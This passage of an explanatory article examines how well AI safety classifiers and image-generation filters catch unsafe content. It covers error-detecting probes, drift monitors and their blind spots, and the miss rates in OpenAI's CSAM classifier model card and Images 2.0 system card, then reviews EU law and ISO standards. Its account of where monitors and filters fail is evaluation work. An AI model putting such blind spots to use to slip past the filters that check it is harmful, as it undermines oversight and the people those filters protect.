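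Two probes worked better than one. The final verdicts agreed with the policy more often in all 60 paired comparisons. The next table shows how the method changed the verdicts of three classifiers on two public datasets.

| Classifier | Dataset | Share of the classifier's misses caught | False alarm rate, before and after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
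| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |

These are substantial improvements for such small probes, but the third column leaves out new misses from the system reversing correct flags. This matters most in the three rows where the false alarm rate fell, since the system must have reversed many flags there. The results also depend on reference labels from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, although these agreed fairly well with human labels (kappa 0.84 and 0.77). When Sandoval and Topcu scored the verdicts against the human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six combinations.

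Where unsafe messages are rare, the method would add many more false alarms for each miss it caught. If it had the same effect on the chatbot filter as on Llama Guard 3 in the second row, it would catch 35 of the 50 misses and add about 31,000 false alarms. An operator would have to recalibrate the probes for ordinary traffic, and the probes would then reverse far fewer passes and catch fewer misses. The probes might be more useful for choosing which passes people should read.

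In principle, the probes can also estimate the miss rate without new labels. Averaging their estimated probability of error over all passed cases gives the unsafe share among passes, but only if the probabilities are accurate enough. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, they were off by a little over one percentage point on average. An error of that size would be more than 200 times the unsafe share among passes in the running example, which is 0.005%.

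The probes are better suited to detecting a large change. Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor that counts verdicts with a low estimated chance of being right, and raises an alarm when the count stays above its usual level. They tested it on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding material from one of ten harm categories that the probes had not seen in training. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. In the median run, the alarm came when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic, after about 420 items of it had gone through. On unchanged traffic, it raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs.

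A simpler monitor that used only the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes. It was slightly slower, at a median of 13.4% of traffic, but had no false alarms. The probes therefore have only a small advantage in detecting changes. Their advantage is clearer in finding individual misses, where probes that used only the score caught a smaller share in every comparison.

Both monitors would be too insensitive for many operators. Unsafe messages make up 0.1% of the chatbot filter's traffic. That share could rise tenfold, to about 1%, and still be far below the level at which these monitors typically raised an alarm.

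After an alarm, the operator labels a fresh sample and retrains the probes. Sandoval and Topcu allowed up to 1,500 labels per alarm, and within that limit the updated system met its earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases. The median number of labels used was 600, far fewer than a random audit would need, because the added material made unsafe examples common in the sample. In the other 21 cases, the remaining option was to retrain the classifier itself. This all requires access to the classifier's internal state, which an operator who rents a filter from another company usually doesn't have. The tests also used recorded English exchanges with a single request and reply, and the researchers decided when each change began and how fast it grew.

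In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several harm categories one after another. After each successful repair, the monitor treated the new mixture as normal traffic. In two of the five sequences, a later category never set off the alarm, so there was no audit and there were no labels to show whether the classifier was missing the new material.

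## Judging a published validation report

An operator can audit its own filter, but a regulator or a company choosing between filters often has to rely on what the developer publishes. Two reports OpenAI published in 2026 show how hard it can be to interpret a detection rate. One, on a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, gives a rate of about 61% for one group of images. The other, on the filters around an image generator, gives 96%. The image generator's filters aren't necessarily better, because their test used a different kind of image and a model supplied the reference labels.

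### Nine questions to ask

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| What counts as unsafe? | The written definition, including how it treats borderline cases |
| Who labelled the cases? | Whether people or models did it, how many judged each case, and how often they disagreed |
| How did the evaluators choose the cases? | The sources, and any step that removed cases before the test |
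| How many cases were unsafe? | The count, overall and for each group, and how many separate sources they came from |
| Which threshold did they use? | The threshold behind each figure, and the data used to choose it |
| How uncertain are the rates? | Confidence intervals, or counts from which a reader can calculate them |
| Which groups did they test separately? | Miss rates for each type of harm, language or group of people that matters |
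| What did they do about passed cases? | How many passed cases people labelled, and how they were sampled |
| What would trigger revalidation? | Specific events, such as a new model or policy, and who has to act on them |

Counts are especially useful. A reader who knows that a filter missed 27 of 685 unsafe cases can calculate both the miss rate and its confidence interval. The interval can't be calculated from a percentage alone.

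When a report leaves a question unanswered, readers can conclude less from it, though the classifier isn't necessarily bad. If the report omits the threshold, for example, a platform can't tell whether its own settings would give the same miss rate.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

Platforms find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of already verified images. A new image has no stored fingerprint, so platforms need a classifier to find it. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than five such classifiers are commercially available, and that buyers usually can't find out how often the classifiers miss abuse. It urges developers to publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, performance and limitations.

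No developer wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures, and some feared that describing a classifier's weaknesses would help people evade it. François and colleagues reply that these people find the weaknesses anyway, and that platforms can't compensate for failures they don't know about.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier, which it offers free to vetted organisations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes it as the first model card for this kind of classifier. ROOST makes open-source tools for safety teams, and its tool Coop included the classifier at launch.

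The definition of "unsafe" matters here because developers build such classifiers in two ways. Some train the classifier on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal material. According to François and colleagues, the combined method can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A miss rate measured only on explicit images with visible faces would leave out those failures.

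OpenAI took the first approach. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting system for such material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. These cases give much firmer reference labels than a quick judgement by a paid annotator. But somebody had already discovered all of these cases, in many instances probably because a platform's existing tools had flagged the images, so the measured miss rate may be too low.

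The card covers an offline evaluation on labelled images, an online evaluation on images from real use, and trials by outside partners. It also has a section on deduplication, which matters because the same abuse image often circulates in cropped or compressed copies.

According to ROOST, OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that it has not tested the classifier on video. The card also explains that precision in use can differ greatly from precision on the offline test set because abuse images are far rarer in use.

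### The gap between racial groups

The offline evaluation includes separate results by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight the results by race. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5–90.3% of those in the other reported groups. The miss rates were therefore about 39% and 10–16%, so the classifier was roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black.

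A small sample could produce a large gap by chance. You can't tell from a percentage how many images were tested, but you can work out the minimum, and a rate that rounds to 61.3% requires at least 31. If the classifier caught 19 of 31, the exact 95% interval for its detection rate is 42% to 78%, which is still below the lowest rate reported for any other group, although that rate is also uncertain. With 300 images, the interval would be about 56% to 67%.

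These intervals assume that the images are independent, but abuse images often come in series from a single case. If the images tagged as Black came from only a few cases, chance could still explain part of the gap. A reader therefore needs to know the number of cases as well as the number of images.

The tags can also be wrong. Suppose that a fifth of the images tagged as Black actually showed other children, and that the classifier caught 88% of those. It would then have caught only about 55% of the images that really showed Black children. Random tagging errors of this kind make a gap look smaller than it is. Rodriguez and colleagues make the more basic objection that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Someone looking for the cause of the gap might learn more from results broken down by skin tone and lighting.

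Another possible cause is a difference in the mix of images. Suppose the classifier missed half of all images of the youngest children and 10% of the rest, whatever the child's race. If the youngest children made up 70% of the images of Black children and 10% of another group's, the miss rates would be 38% and 14%. Evaluators could check this by comparing racial groups within each age group. Black children would be less well protected whichever the cause, but the remedy here would be more training images of very young children of every race.

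Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap and show improvement. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the result, and point out that nobody can tell whether other classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish model cards. They think similar gaps are likely elsewhere. A platform that rejected OpenAI's classifier in favour of one with no published gap could easily end up with a larger gap.

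The article's overall verdict is that organisations now have the critical information they need to use such a system as effectively as possible. That seems too generous, because a platform also needs to know how the classifier performs on its own uploads. Camille François, who co-wrote the article, is the founding president of ROOST, so the assessment isn't entirely independent of the launch, though this doesn't weaken the criticism of the gap.

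### Fewer flags, but how many misses?

The main online result compares the new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with OpenAI's existing tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested both on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the first estimate. If the number of abusive images found stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52%, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.9.

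Suppose an old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, and a new one flags 520, of which the same 200 are abusive. False alarms fall from 800 to 320, which is an improvement for the people who review the flags. But the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

| Abusive images among all uploads | Found by both tools | Missed by both | Miss rate of each tool |
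|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 220 | 200 | 20 | 9% |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 80% |

In all three rows, OpenAI would find that the new tool raises 48% fewer flags than the old one and finds as many abusive images. That result would support replacing the old tool in each case, but a platform in the last row would also urgently need other safeguards.

If the tools had found partly different images, the overlap could be used to estimate how many images both missed, though the estimate would be too low if they tended to miss the same ones. Measuring this directly requires people to label uploads that both tools passed. That is difficult because abuse images are rare, distressing, and illegal to possess in most countries. User reports are a poor substitute because, as Dobi and colleagues point out, some users don't report content they were looking for.

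Hash matching could provide an easier check. A platform could run the classifier on uploads already identified as known abuse images and count how many it misses. Hash matching compares fingerprints instead of judging what a picture shows, so its errors should be largely unrelated to the classifier's. However, the result would apply only to known images, and the developer would have to identify any used in training.

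Newsroom America also gives results from three early partners. Each one measures something different.

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision at a high threshold on one platform |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | The platform's rules for bans as well as the classifier's precision |
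| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | The detection rate for one type of material, among cases already identified |

Only SafetyKit's result gives any information about misses. More information on precision will probably follow, because an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC before it can use the classifier. ROOST doesn't mention a similar condition for images the classifier passes. It also warns that reports to child safety hotlines may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. The number of reports therefore can't show whether the classifier is missing more or less than before.

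François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC hold a secure collection of verified images and run developers' classifiers on it. Developers would receive separate results for each type of content and group of people without seeing the images. This would make classifiers comparable for the first time. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card. The collection would still contain only abuse that somebody had found. The body holding it would also have to limit how often developers could submit new versions, because otherwise they could gradually fit their classifiers to the test.

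### When a model supplies the reference labels

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the filters around an image generator. A prompt layer checks the user's request, and an image layer checks the pictures that go into and come out of the generator. The generator also has a thinking mode, in which it reasons and uses tools before it produces an image. To test the filters, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. An automated grader judged the resulting images, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten of its judgements as the reference label.

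| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The card gives counts, so a reader can calculate the intervals. The exact 95% interval for the combined miss rate is 2.6% to 5.7% in standard mode and 9.6% to 15.9% in thinking mode. The thinking-mode interval is probably too narrow. That mode produced so few violating images at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, and images from the same prompt are likely to be related.

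The counts also show that the two layers complement each other well. If their misses were unrelated, 2.9% of the violating images would get past both layers in standard mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures are only slightly higher.

All these rates depend on the grader. The 96.1% is the share of images the grader labelled as violating that the filters would have caught. A harmful image that both miss counts as a safe result. Repeating the judgement ten times reduces random errors, but if the grader can't interpret a coded symbol, it will probably get the image wrong all ten times. Like the grader, the image layer is a model that reasons about OpenAI's policies, so it may well fail on the same images.

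A few such errors would change the miss rate substantially. The grader judged 2,427 of the standard-mode images to be harmless. If it was wrong about 1% of them, or 24 images, and the filters missed all 24, the true miss rate would be 7.2% (51 / 709) instead of 3.9%. The same assumptions would raise the thinking-mode miss rate from 12.5% to about 23%. The card doesn't report any human checks of the images the grader judged harmless.

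The card gives no false alarm rate for this test either. Filters that blocked every image would detect 100% of the violating ones, so the 96.1% doesn't show how many harmless images the filters also block. The card also doesn't give separate rates for violence, sexual content and the other categories tested. For dangerous biology, OpenAI tested the image layer on a special set of 772 images. It reports only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters, although that many images could have given a fairly precise estimate.

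OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of attempts in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode ended safely. The filters missed three times as large a share of violating images in thinking mode, but the generator produced far fewer such images in that mode (6.7% of images instead of 22.0%), so the two figures are nearly equal. They are useful for judging the whole product, but the miss rates are more useful for someone who wants to use the same filters with another generator. As OpenAI points out, none of the figures cover ordinary requests, since every prompt was an attempt to produce a forbidden image.

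### What laws and standards require

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies. Article 15 requires a platform to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. They must also reassess their risks at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

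The Act doesn't specify which errors the rate should include. A platform could report overall accuracy, but the keyword filter that Wei and colleagues built had high accuracy while missing most toxic comments. A platform could also report the share of automated removals that it reversed on appeal. That would be informative about false alarms but would reveal little about harmful posts the classifier missed, because people rarely appeal against a decision to leave their own post up.

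The EU's AI Act has stricter rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and be tested on representative data, and the developer has to declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the developer also has to describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and the developer has to monitor the system in use. But much of the supporting documentation goes to the authorities, not the public.

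Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties don't generally cover a chatbot filter. They may cover a classifier that acts as a safety component in a machine or a medical device. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A developer has to check the current text for the applicable date.

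ISO 21448 (2022), a safety standard for road vehicles, deals directly with dangers nobody has thought of. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera system fails to recognise an overturned lorry. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests how the system responds to known hazards, searches for unknown ones, for example through long test drives, and has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring continues after the vehicle goes on sale.

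ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this approach to machine learning in vehicles. Developers who follow it manage training and test data as part of the safety work and support their claims with a documented argument. Neither document sets a maximum miss rate for a classifier. The manufacturer chooses and justifies a target, so a reader has to judge whether the target is strict enough and whether the test was large enough to show that the classifier meets it.

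The rules are most helpful on how developers chose their data, which groups they tested and when they should test again. Neither EU law sets a minimum number of unsafe test cases or calls for confidence intervals, though the US guidance on scan-reading software does call for the intervals. The EU laws also don't expressly require people to label a random sample of the cases a classifier passed, so a platform could publish everything the Digital Services Act explicitly requires without ever looking for unsafe content its classifier missed.
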